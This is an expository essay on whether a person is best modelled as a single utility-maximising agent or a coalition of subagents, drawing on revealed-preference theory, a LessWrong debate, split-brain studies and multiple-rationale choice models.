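# Is a person one agent or a coalition of subagents? What choices can and cannot reveal

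## What counts as one agent, and what counts as several

People often want things they cannot have together, and there are two main ways to model how they choose. Economists usually treat the person as one agent with one set of preferences, which they infer from the person's choices. A rival family of models, developed by economists, psychologists and philosophers, treats the person as a coalition of subagents, each with its own aims, that compete or bargain over what the person does. The two kinds of model sometimes predict different behaviour, but often they predict the same behaviour, and then choices alone cannot show which is right.

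Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, describes a diner who wants a tasty dinner but also wants little salt and sugar, because a doctor has warned of high blood pressure and high blood sugar. On the single-agent model, the diner has one ranking of dishes, which already reflects the trade-off between taste, salt and sugar. On the coalition model, there are three rankings, one for each concern, and some rule combines them to determine what the diner orders.

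The coalition idea is far older than economics. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite because he thought one thing cannot pull in opposite directions at once. Freud divided the mind into the id, the ego and the superego. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), described the mind as made of many simple processes, none of which is itself a mind. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who put the alarm clock across the room to keep their sleepy morning selves from switching it off. The philosopher Jon Elster, who collected many such accounts in *The Multiple Self* (1986), thought we should not take talk of several selves very literally except in pathological cases.

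An agent is a system whose behaviour is well described as pursuing one set of preferences, given its beliefs. Beliefs matter because people can choose something by mistake. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) uses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. A subagent is a part of a person to which a model assigns its own preferences. A coalition is a set of subagents together with a rule (weighting, taking turns, voting, veto or bargaining) that combines their aims into one course of action.

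Subagents can be thin or thick. A thin subagent is only a set of preferences, like the diner's ranking of dishes by salt. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) describes the selves in such models as fictitious and gives "motivations" and "priorities" as other names for them. A thick subagent also has beliefs, makes plans, and can bargain with the other subagents or try to outwit them. Schelling's alarm-setter is thick because the alarm-setter predicts what the sleeper will do and acts to prevent it. The selves in *The prisoners may be in two minds* are somewhat thick, since several independent selves exist in a person at the same time and play a game. Such a game can have many equilibria, which are combinations of moves where no player can gain by changing only their own move. The paper uses this to explain why people can choose differently when a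 problem is described in two logically equivalent ways, since the wording may move the selves to a different equilibrium. Saying that a person has thick subagents claims much more than saying that they have thin ones, and it needs correspondingly more evidence.

### Preferences and what purchases reveal

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever the person ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C. If the number of options is finite, these two properties guarantee a utility function, a numerical score such that the agent always chooses the available option with the highest score. Numbering the options from worst to best produces one. The scores don't measure pleasure, and only their order matters, so scores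 of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same agent as scores of 1, 50 and 51.

Earlier economists had thought of utility as something close to pleasure, and by the 1930s most had given up on measuring it. Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even the most modern analysis of consumers "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from purchases, which anyone can observe. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires that if a person chooses A when B is available, they never choose B when A is available.

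WARP compares only two choices at a time, so it misses longer loops, such as choosing A over B in one shop, B over C in another, and C over A in a third. Hendrik Houthakker closed that gap in 1950 by ruling out cycles of any length. Both Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible price and income (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Nobody has such data, but Afriat (1964) needed only a finite list of purchases in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which reached a journal in 1967. Hal Varian later renamed Afriat's condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

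A purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over any bundle that cost the same or less at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. GARP holds if no cycle of these revealed preferences includes a strict one.

Suppose apples cost 2 euros and pears 1 euro, and a shopper spends 10 euros on 4 apples and 2 pears. A basket of 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost 8 euros. Later the prices swap, and the shopper spends 10 euros on 2 apples and 4 pears, when 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost 8. Each time, the shopper passes over a cheaper basket that they buy on the other occasion.

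No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases. Here U(4,2) means the utility of 4 apples and 2 pears. On the first occasion, the shopper chose that bundle but could have bought 3 apples and 4 pears for exactly 10 euros, so U(4,2) must be at least U(3,4). Since an extra apple is an improvement, U(3,4) is greater than U(2,4), so U(4,2) is also greater than U(2,4). On the second occasion, the shopper chose 2 apples and 4 pears but could have bought 4 apples and 3 pears for exactly 10 euros. By the same reasoning, U(2,4) is greater than U(4,2), which contradicts the first result.

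This argument depends on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some such assumption the hypothesis of utility maximisation has no testable content, because a constant utility function, which makes a shopper indifferent between all baskets, fits every possible list of purchases.

Afriat's theorem states that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with quantity fits all of them. The proof builds this function from two numbers for each purchase, a utility u and a positive λ for how much an extra euro was worth at that purchase. For any two baskets i and j, uⱼ can be at most uᵢ plus λᵢ times the cost of j minus the cost of i, both at the prices of purchase i. In the fruit example, the second basket was 2 euros cheaper than the first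 at the first prices, so u₂ can be at most u₁ − 2λ₁. The first basket was likewise 2 euros cheaper at the second prices, so u₁ can be at most u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, they yield a utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) concludes that assuming a concave utility function therefore has the same empirical content as the seemingly much weaker assumption that a shopper can always improve on a basket by some small change.

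Real purchases rarely satisfy GARP perfectly, so economists also use a consistency score between 0 and 1 to measure how close a person comes.

A person who passes Afriat's test is an agent only in the modest sense defined above. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies the same theorem to radar systems, to find out whether a radar divides its beam among targets as if it maximised a utility function. A radar could pass, because the test checks only the pattern of behaviour and not what produces it.

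Failing the test is just as hard to interpret. Two subagents taking turns would make exactly those fruit purchases if one wanted two apples with every pear and the other wanted two pears with every apple. So would a single shopper whose tastes changed between purchases, or who bought the second basket for a friend. In another example that Beck discusses, Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee one day and tea the next. She prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she has an important meeting and wants calm nerves. Her choices look inconsistent if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but they are consistent if the options are "coffee on a free day" and "tea before a meeting". One utility function can fit almost any set of choices if the options are described in enough detail.

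Coalition models have the same weakness. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) showed in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a complete theory of how the selves combine their preferences typically makes no testable predictions unless it also limits the number of selves. So researchers can test a single-agent model only if they fix the description of the options in advance, and a coalition model only if they limit the number of subagents in advance.

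### Prediction, mechanism and whose preferences count

Someone who asks whether a person is one agent or several may be asking which model better predicts the person's choices, which model describes the process in the head that produces them, or whose preferences should count when a doctor or a government wants to do the person good and the person's own motives disagree. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A single utility function might predict all of a shopper's purchases even if each one resulted from a conflict between motives. Someone could accept that this conflict exists and still think that outsiders should defer to whatever the shopper ends up choosing, on the ground that choices deserve respect in themselves.

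The phrase "revealed preference" covers several doctrines, which makes these questions easy to confuse. Beck distinguishes between the research programme that began with Samuelson, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. If the last claim is true, anyone who chooses consistently is one agent by definition, and psychologists have no further facts about preferences to discover.

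Beck rejects the view that preferences and choices are the same thing, for two reasons. Choices reveal preferences only with the help of assumptions about beliefs, as Sam's wasabi shows. Economists also cite preferences as causes of choices, which would make no sense if the two were the same. Beck defends the view that a preference is whatever state plays a certain causal role in producing choices. On that view, a utility function carries some information about mechanism, since it rules out every mechanism that could not have produced the whole set of choices. An observer who saw Thoma's coffee drinker only on free days would credit her with a plain preference for coffee, and would be wrong about both how she decides and what she will drink before the meeting. This seems right, but ruling out some mechanisms falls far short of identifying one, because many mechanisms that differ internally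 could still produce the same choices.

### When a coalition looks like one agent

Suppose the diner has two thin subagents, one for taste and one for health, and both score the same three dishes, giving each a mark out of ten. For each dish, the coalition weights the taste score by w and the health score by 1 − w and adds the two. It then orders the dish with the highest total.

| Dish | Taste | Health | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
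|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramen | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Grilled fish | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Salad | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

As long as w stays at 0.5, the diner orders fish whenever it is available, and salad when the kitchen has only salad and ramen. The column of totals is itself a utility function. It gives every dish one number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, and a single agent with those numbers would order the same dish from every menu. In general, a coalition with any number of subagents and any fixed weights makes the same choices as a single agent if it always maximises the weighted sum of its members' utilities.

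The equivalence also holds in the other direction. We can write any utility function as the sum of two parts by choosing any function as the first part and subtracting it from the original to get the second. We can then treat each part as the utility function of a subagent. So if we can model a person as one agent, we can also model them as a coalition, in infinitely many ways, without changing any predictions.

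Hosoya gives a reason to use weighted sums by restating a theorem about societies that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that every member of a society, and the society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. Hosoya considers the indifference condition too strong for real societies, because a society that meets it cannot be more cautious about risk than its members are, but argues that this isn't a problem when the "members" are one diner's criteria for dinner. That is plausible for thin subagents, but a thick subagent could have its own attitude to risk, in which case the objection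 would apply.

Even subagents that bargain with each other can make the same choices as a single agent. In John Nash's model of bargaining, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if talks broke down. If those fallback positions never change, the product gives each option one fixed score, and the parties choose the option with the highest score, as a single agent would.

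Majority voting, by contrast, can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the diner has a third concern, cost, and the three subagents rank the dishes as follows: taste puts ramen first, then fish, then salad; health puts fish first, then salad, then ramen; cost puts salad first, then ramen, then fish. Ramen beats fish, fish beats salad, and salad beats ramen, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent this cycle, even though the subagents and the voting rule stayed the same.

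An observer cannot distinguish a weighted coalition from a single agent while the weights stay fixed. In the table, the diner switches from fish to ramen once w passes 0.625. Whether such a change reveals the coalition depends on what moves the weight. *Collective and unitary models* (Browning, Chiappori and Lechene, 2004) shows this for couples who maximise a weighted sum of the two partners' utilities. If the weight depends on prices or on the couple's total spending, their purchases will generally not fit any single utility function. If it depends only on something that doesn't affect prices or the budget, such as which partner earns the money, a single utility function still fits for each division of earnings, and an analyst may describe the change as a shift in the household's tastes. Similarly, "tiredness gives the taste subagent more weight" and "tired people like ramen more" predict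 the same orders from the diner.

So evidence for a coalition has to be something that a change of taste can't easily explain. The same person might choose differently between two dishes depending on what else is on the menu, which would violate contraction consistency, the rule that someone who picks an option from a menu also picks it from every smaller menu that contains it. The balance between subagents might shift as one reward draws near. Some subagents might hold a veto, so that the person refuses to swap either of two options for the other. In *Torn between want and should*, Borah and Garg (2020) propose something close to a veto, in which a person with a "want-self" and a "should-self" in conflict first eliminates the worst options. Without any of these patterns, the evidence must come from brain activity or people's own reports of their conflicts, which economists who accept only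 choices as evidence rule out.

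## The argument that one body makes one agent

A person has only one body to carry out whatever happens in their head, and some people take this as a reason to treat the person as one agent. A 2010 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, contains blunt statements of this argument and the main objections to it. The exchange appears in the comments under SilasBarta's post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, which deals with a related problem. In the post, a traveller is dying in a desert, and a being that predicts behaviour perfectly will rescue the traveller only if it foresees that the traveller will then pay it one cent. Travellers who pay may care a little about the rescuer's gain, or they may be entirely selfish but follow a decision rule that honours such debts, since travellers without one die. SilasBarta points out that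 both explanations predict the same behaviour.

In the comments, pjeby objected that people don't maximise utility at all. pjeby favours perceptual control theory, on which people act to keep what they perceive, including their own feelings, within a range they find tolerable. timtyler defended utility and argued that a human acts like a single agent in at least one important sense, because each of us has a single brain and a single body. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

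1. A person has one brain and one body.
2. A body can follow only one course of action at a time, so any conflict between a person's goals ends in one course of action.
3. An observer can infer from a person's actions what the person prefers.
4. Therefore a person is one agent, at least to the extent that revealed preference is a useful method for studying people.

Even this modest conclusion requires another premise. A person is one agent only if their actions fit one set of preferences, but a body could follow one course of action after another without those actions fitting any single set.

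### An orange yesterday, an apple today

pjeby doubted that an observer can read preferences off actions in the first place. Someone who sees a customer buy an orange doesn't know what the customer gave up for it, which might have been an apple, a coffee or an earlier bus home. A body's movements show what a person did, but revealed preference also requires the menu. Experimenters solve this problem by setting the menu themselves, and outside the laboratory it often remains unsolved.

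pjeby's other objection was that people plainly break WARP. Someone who feels like an orange one day and an apple the next, when both fruits are available on both days, has already broken it.

timtyler answered that WARP is not the weakest form of revealed preference, and prices show why this is right. Suppose each fruit costs 1 euro on both days. The purchases then reveal that the orange is at least as good as the apple and that the apple is at least as good as the orange. GARP permits this, because neither preference is strict and the customer may simply be indifferent. Indifference is easy to test, since a few cents off either fruit should then settle the choice. But if the customer buys the orange on a day when the apple is cheaper, and the apple on a day when the orange is cheaper, GARP fails too, as it did for the shopper with apples and pears. So an appetite that changes from day to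 day does not always refute the single-agent model, but it does if people will pay to follow it.

### Deep Blue and the joint bank account

pjeby argued that a single body means little if the brain inside it is full of conflicting goals. timtyler replied, "You only have one body—and it is going to do something," and compared a person to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue's reasons to advance a pawn often conflicted with its reasons to protect its king, yet it always made a move.

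According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the machine settled such conflicts with an evaluation function that scored positions. The function's parameters set how much a safe king mattered compared with, for example, an advantage in space in the centre. The system found good values for these parameters by analysing thousands of master games. In the terms used for the diner, Deep Blue was a coalition with fixed weights, and such a coalition makes the same choices as a single agent. The example therefore shows that one agent can have conflicting goals.

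But Deep Blue's unity came from its single evaluation function. If the engineers had given it an aggressive function and a cautious one and alternated between them, it would still have made one move at a time, but from the same position it could have preferred a pawn advance to a king move in one game and the reverse in the next. Counting physical parts doesn't show how many agents there are either. Deep Blue ran on 30 linked processors and 480 special chess chips, but we would still count it as one player.

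A single stream of choices is not enough to establish a single chooser, because a group of people can also produce one. A couple with a joint bank account gets one bank statement, even if one partner does the shopping in odd weeks and the other in even weeks. A committee of three may place exactly one order each evening, but if its members rank dishes as the diner's taste, health and cost subagents did, its choices will run in the same cycle.

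A defender could answer that the parts of a person, unlike the members of a couple, can never separate, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate. That is a fair point about thick subagents, which can plan ahead, but cooperation doesn't have to produce consistent choices. The couple cooperated by taking turns, and their bank statement was inconsistent as a result.

### Can a utility function model anyone?

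timtyler also made a much stronger claim, which would remove the need to argue about bodies at all. If a utility function can be any function that a computer could calculate, then some utility function models any agent whose behaviour a computer could calculate.

Later discussions on LessWrong turned on a construction by the researcher Daniel Dewey that proves the claim. Let h stand for everything a person has perceived and done so far, including the menu now in front of them, and let A(h) be what the person does next. Define a utility function U over histories and actions:

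U(h, a) = 1 if a = A(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises U does exactly what the person does. The construction works even for the committee with the cyclic votes, because U scores each order together with the menu it was made from, rather than scoring dishes. It gives 1 to "order ramen when the menu is ramen and fish" and 1 to "order fish when the menu is fish and salad", and these no longer conflict.

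Nobody can calculate U without already knowing A(h). The model first computes what the person will do, labels that action with a 1, and then picks the action with the 1. One critic compared the label to a cog that spins without driving anything. As timtyler's side replied, the result is still a utility maximiser, but the same is true of couples, parliaments and thermostats, so it can't be a reason to think that a person is one agent and a parliament is not.

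A more famous theorem doesn't fill the gap either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them. But as another commenter in the 2010 thread pointed out, the theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms. We need experiments to find that out.

pjeby's answer to the universality claim was about length. timtyler had said that engineers can model a bridge on a computer even though the model consists of bits and the bridge of atoms, so a utility function can model a person without resembling what happens inside one. pjeby's complaint was that the utility function would take too many bits. Astronomers could reproduce the movements of the planets with enough crystal spheres, but Newton's theory makes the same predictions from a much shorter description. A method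 that fits every possible behaviour equally well gives no reason to expect one behaviour over another.

For example, suppose someone eats either an apple or an orange every day for 100 days. A list of the choices takes 100 bits, one for each day, and doesn't help predict day 101. If the person ate an apple on 90 of the days, a code based on the rule "apple nine times out of ten" can record the sequence in about 47 bits, plus a few for the rule. If the person alternated, the rule "whichever fruit you didn't have yesterday" reduces the record to one bit for the first day, plus the rule. Dewey's function does no better than the list unless someone first finds a short rule for A(h), and then the predictions come from that rule rather than from the function.

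This defeats the universality claim as an argument that people are single agents, but it does not defeat utility functions in general, because some of them are short. Nor did pjeby show that a model built from tolerances would be shorter. Another commenter asked what a person does when several options keep everything within the tolerable range, or when none does. Without answers to both questions, the theory makes no prediction in those cases. Coalition models face the same test of length, and one that adds a new subagent for every surprising choice is no better than a list of the choices.

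### What redescription costs

Redescribing the options is a simpler way to make the fruit eater's choices consistent than Dewey's function. Yesterday the person chose an orange, and today they chose "an apple after yesterday's orange". These are different options, so the choices no longer contradict each other. The choices of Thoma's coffee drinker became consistent in the same way once her options included the meeting.

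The more patterns of behaviour a redescription allows, the less it predicts. A person who chooses an apple or an orange each day for ten days can produce 1,024 different sequences. The table shows how many of them fit a fixed strict ranking of the options, under three ways of describing what the person chooses.

| Description of the options | Sequences that fit, out of 1,024 | Forecast for day 11 |
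|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 2 | The same fruit as always |
| Apple or orange, given yesterday's fruit | 6 | Usually definite after three days |
| Apple or orange, given the date | 1,024 | None |

If the options are described only as apples and oranges, the person must always eat the same fruit to be consistent. If the description includes yesterday's fruit, they may also alternate, or switch after the first day and stay with the new fruit. This allows three times as many sequences but still rules out more than 99 per cent of possible ten-day sequences, so a person who alternates for ten days provides evidence for the richer description. If the description includes the date, each option comes up only once, so the person can't contradict themselves and the model can't be refuted, because it predicts nothing.

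A good redescription should also predict choices beyond the data that prompted it. If the person alternates because they tire of a fruit, they should tire of other foods too, and after a few days without any fruit, the last one they ate should affect their choice less. Adding the date to the description gives no such predictions to check.

Even successfully redescribing the choices as those of one agent does not rule out a coalition, because two subagents taking turns, one always wanting apples and the other always wanting oranges, would also alternate. Only a test that distinguishes tiring of a fruit from taking turns, such as the few days without fruit, can favour one explanation over the other.

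### Patients with a divided brain

Everyone in the LessWrong exchange assumed that a person has one brain. Split-brain patients make even this premise uncertain. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres, to keep severe epileptic seizures from spreading between them. They first did so in the early 1940s, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*. The operation does not separate the hemispheres completely. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note in *Split-Brain*, a review written jointly by researchers on both sides of the debate, that surgeons cut the smaller connections in only some patients, and that the structures below the cortex remain intact in all of them.

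Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point where the eyes are looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested one hemisphere at a time by showing an object on one side of the visual field or placing it in one hand. Patients could name an object on the right. When it was on the left, they typically said there was nothing there, yet their left hand could pick out the correct object from several. In a recorded demonstration, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why.

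Joe also played a guessing game against himself. A number appeared on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues suggest that Joe may have known the number all along and that the game only helped him find the word, although it looks like two agents in conversation.

These experiments are better evidence for two sets of beliefs than for two sets of preferences. Joe followed the experimenter's instructions both in speech and with his left hand, but the two responses drew on different information. Conflicts between the hands are closer to evidence of different preferences. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. An observer would infer different preferences depending on which hand they watched.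 The patients, however, treat the hand as an annoying limb that misbehaves, and do not report a second personality. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such episodes may be limited to the first period after surgery, before patients learn to coordinate the two sides. Later, most patients behave so normally that others notice nothing.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic results in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, counts five experiments, in which the patients located, identified or compared shapes and pictures on a screen. They answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, while an eye-tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre. As in earlier work, they could not say whether a shape on the left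 matched one on the right. On the classic account, they should also have been unable to report things on the left aloud or with the right hand, but they could. They performed well above chance on both sides of the screen however they answered, even on trials where they felt confident. A later study, *Unified tactile detection and localisation in split-brain patients*, found that patients could also detect and locate a touch anywhere on the body, whichever hand they answered with. The subtitle of *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) sums up the group's position as "a single conscious agent with split perception".

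*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), a reply that Gazzaniga co-wrote, offered other explanations. Information might pass through the intact structures below the cortex. A hemisphere might control the hand on its own side well enough to point. Or, in what the paper calls cross-cueing, one hemisphere might signal the other through the body, for example with a tiny movement of the eyes or face. The paper's best example of cross-cueing is a patient known as LB, who could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. He took longer for larger digits and explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out".

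Volz and colleagues illustrate hand control with a patient known as JW. When JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words into one idea. So the experimenters tried "hot" and "dog". His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a sausage in a bun. Apparently each hemisphere had guided the hand in turn. If Volz and colleagues are right about the cause, this is a direct counterexample to the argument from one body, because two separate sources controlled one hand as it made a single drawing.

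Pinto's group found cross-cueing implausible because patients can inform both hemispheres by moving their eyes, and so have little reason to learn secret signals. The group also estimates that such signals carry about one bit, too little for most of its tasks. LB's case seems to conflict with this estimate, since picking one digit out of eight takes three bits, though nobody knows whether his information travelled through muscles or through the lower brain. LB was also slow, which suggests that response times could settle the matter, but Volz and colleagues complained that Pinto's group had not reported how long the patients took to answer aloud. The two sides also disagree about what the 2017 data show. The original paper reports that patients recognised objects well above chance however they answered, while Volz and colleagues read it as showing that information about location crossed between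 the hemispheres but information about identity did not.

Volz and colleagues also cite two older experiments in which split-brain patients outperformed healthy people. In one, patients remembered two different sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which healthy volunteers failed to do. In the other, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides, while healthy volunteers were no faster. These results are good evidence that the hemispheres can process things independently, but weaker evidence for two agents, because a single agent could use two independent processors, as Deep Blue used many chips.

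In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how one mind could fail to compare two shapes it has seen. They tested one patient, DDC, who had also taken part in 2017. In up to 144 trials, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds and DDC said whether they matched. He did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, but not when they were on opposite sides. He was highly confident on 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of the same-side trials. In a second experiment, a circle or square appeared first, followed by a mark that told DDC whether to report the shape or ignore it. He could combine the shape and the mark even when they appeared on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the surgery had broken the automatic merging of the two sides but left a slower, deliberate process intact. That fits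 the results, but the choice between a circle and a square is only one bit of information, and they estimate that cross-cueing could carry that much.

The most recent patient study favours the classic account. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three patients with a fully cut corpus callosum and a fourth, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other.

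| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 70 to 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Guessing would give 20 to 25 per cent. TJ insisted that she felt nothing when an object lay in her left hand, although she could locate every touch on that hand with its thumb. She also failed to arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

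Bekir and colleagues report no sign of the unified responding that Pinto's group described. Their evidence is convincing for TJ, but the other two patients completed too few trials to tell a weak ability from none. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which narrowly missed the threshold for beating chance. Time may explain part of the disagreement. Bekir and colleagues tested the three within three years of surgery, whereas Jarrett notes that Pinto's patients had their surgery many years before testing. If patients slowly learn to pass information by other routes, both sets of results could be correct. All four of Bekir's patients had intact structures below the cortex, so those structures alone do not restore unity within three years, but a centimetre of the corpus callosum seems to be enough.

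Theorists still disagree about what split-brain patients imply for everyone else. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, published in 2026, argues that the unity of the conscious mind is only apparent, even in people with a whole brain. Whichever account is right, we can't count agents by counting brains and bodies. If split-brain patients contain two agents, then a body can behave normally for years with two agents in it. If they contain one, then being one agent doesn't depend on having a well-connected brain.

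The experiments also mostly test what patients know, but being one agent is a matter of preferences. De Haan and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to measuring these. A patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two hemispheres that chose independently and at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Agreement on nearly every trial would suggest a single chooser, provided there was no reason to prefer any of the options, because two agents with the same tastes would also agree.

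## A diner who changes his order: counting the preferences behind a set of choices

A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant can have chicken or steak and orders chicken. When he learns that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, he switches to steak. This story, from *Games and Decisions* (1957) by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, is the standard example of a choice that depends on what else is on the menu.

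The diner picks steak from the full menu, but he picks chicken when the frog's legs are removed and steak is still available. This violates contraction consistency, the rule that an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. Many economists call this rule independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If someone obeys contraction consistency on every menu and always picks exactly one option, a single ranking explains all their choices. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, give a simple way to find it. The person chooses from all the options, and that choice ranks first. They then choose from the remaining options, and that choice ranks second, and so on until every option is ranked. This list also predicts their choice from any other menu. They already chose that menu's highest-ranked option when everything else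 on the menu was available, so contraction consistency requires them to choose it again. The diner's list would be steak, chicken, frog's legs, which wrongly predicts only his choice from the menu of chicken and steak.

### What the diner learns from the frog's legs

The diner can still be a single agent if the menu changes his beliefs. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) connects the story with what the economist Amartya Sen called the "epistemic value of the menu". A kitchen that serves frog's legs probably has a good cook, and a good cook matters more for steak than for chicken.

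Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the diner, a bad steak 0, and chicken 6 whoever cooks it. He should order steak if he thinks the chance of a good cook is above 60 per cent. If he starts at 50 per cent, steak is worth 5 on average and he orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise his estimate to 80 per cent, steak is worth 8 on average and he switches, although his utility function hasn't changed.

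This explanation redescribes the options as "steak from an unknown kitchen" and "steak from a good kitchen", but it also makes new predictions. An excellent review should have the same effect as frog's legs. The diner should order steak even if the frog's legs have sold out, and frog's legs should not affect his order at a restaurant he knows well. A theory on which the mere presence of frog's legs puts a steak-loving subagent in charge would predict that he switches to steak at the familiar restaurant, but not when the frog's legs have sold out.

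Beliefs about quality don't explain every violation. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who tries to be as moral as possible but becomes entirely selfish if the most moral option would hurt too much. If a charity asks this person for 10 euros, giving it is the most moral option and doesn't hurt too much, so the person gives. If the charity also suggests 100 euros, that becomes the most moral option. Giving that much would hurt too much, so the person gives nothing, and the charity loses 10 euros by adding an option the person rejects.

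A small change to the rule removes the violation. The person now chooses the most moral option if it meets a fixed moral standard, and otherwise the most comfortable one. If only the 100-euro gift meets the standard, the person gives 100 euros whenever the charity suggests it and otherwise gives nothing. The ranking "100 euros, nothing, 10 euros" fits these choices. Both rules describe a conflict between morality and comfort, but the choices reveal two motives only under the original rule.

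### How many rankings the choices need

Kalai and colleagues propose a way to analyse such choices without knowing anything about the options. They look for a set of rankings where, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above the others available. They call each ranking a rationale, and the explanation a rationalization by multiple rationales. The diner needs two rationales. He uses "steak, chicken, frog's legs" when frog's legs are on the menu, and "chicken, steak, frog's legs" when they are not.

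Some set of rankings always works. With N options, we could write N rankings, each with a different option on top, and then explain every choice by the ranking that starts with it. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 rankings are always enough:

1. Pick an option b that the person does not choose from the full menu.
2. For each of the other N − 1 options, write a ranking that puts that option first and b second.
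3. If the person chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice.
4. If the person chooses b, the menu can't be the full one, so it lacks some option x. In the ranking that puts x first and b second, b is the best option available.

If we apply this recipe to the diner, with chicken as b, we get the rankings "steak, chicken, frog's legs" and "frog's legs, chicken, steak". Together they fit all his choices, but the second puts frog's legs first, even though he never orders them.

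Most possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings, and Kalai and colleagues prove that the share needing fewer shrinks to zero as N grows. Suppose N − 2 or fewer rankings explain a pattern. We can adjust them so that no two have the same option on top, which leaves at least two options, a and b, that top no ranking. Let T be the set of options that top the rankings in which a stands above b. We can assume T contains at most half of the options other than a and b, since otherwise we can swap the names of a and b. Take any menu that contains a, b and all of T. The person can never choose a from it, because every ranking puts either b or a member of T above a. With 20 options, at least 512 menus fit this description, and a random pattern would almost certainly include a choice of a from at least one of them. Their formula implies that fewer than 19 rankings can explain fewer than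 0.2 per cent of all patterns over 20 options.

This theorem doesn't mean that a typical person needs 19 rankings, because people don't choose at random. But sensible people can still need several. Sen imagined a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, and the economist Daniel McFadden mentioned diners who order the second-cheapest wine. Number four slices from 1, the largest, to 4, the smallest. Two rankings, "2, 1, 4, 3" and "3, 4, 1, 2", explain all the guest's choices. From slices 1, 2 and 4 she takes slice 2, which ranks highest on the first list, and from slices 1 and 3 she takes slice 3, which ranks highest on the second.

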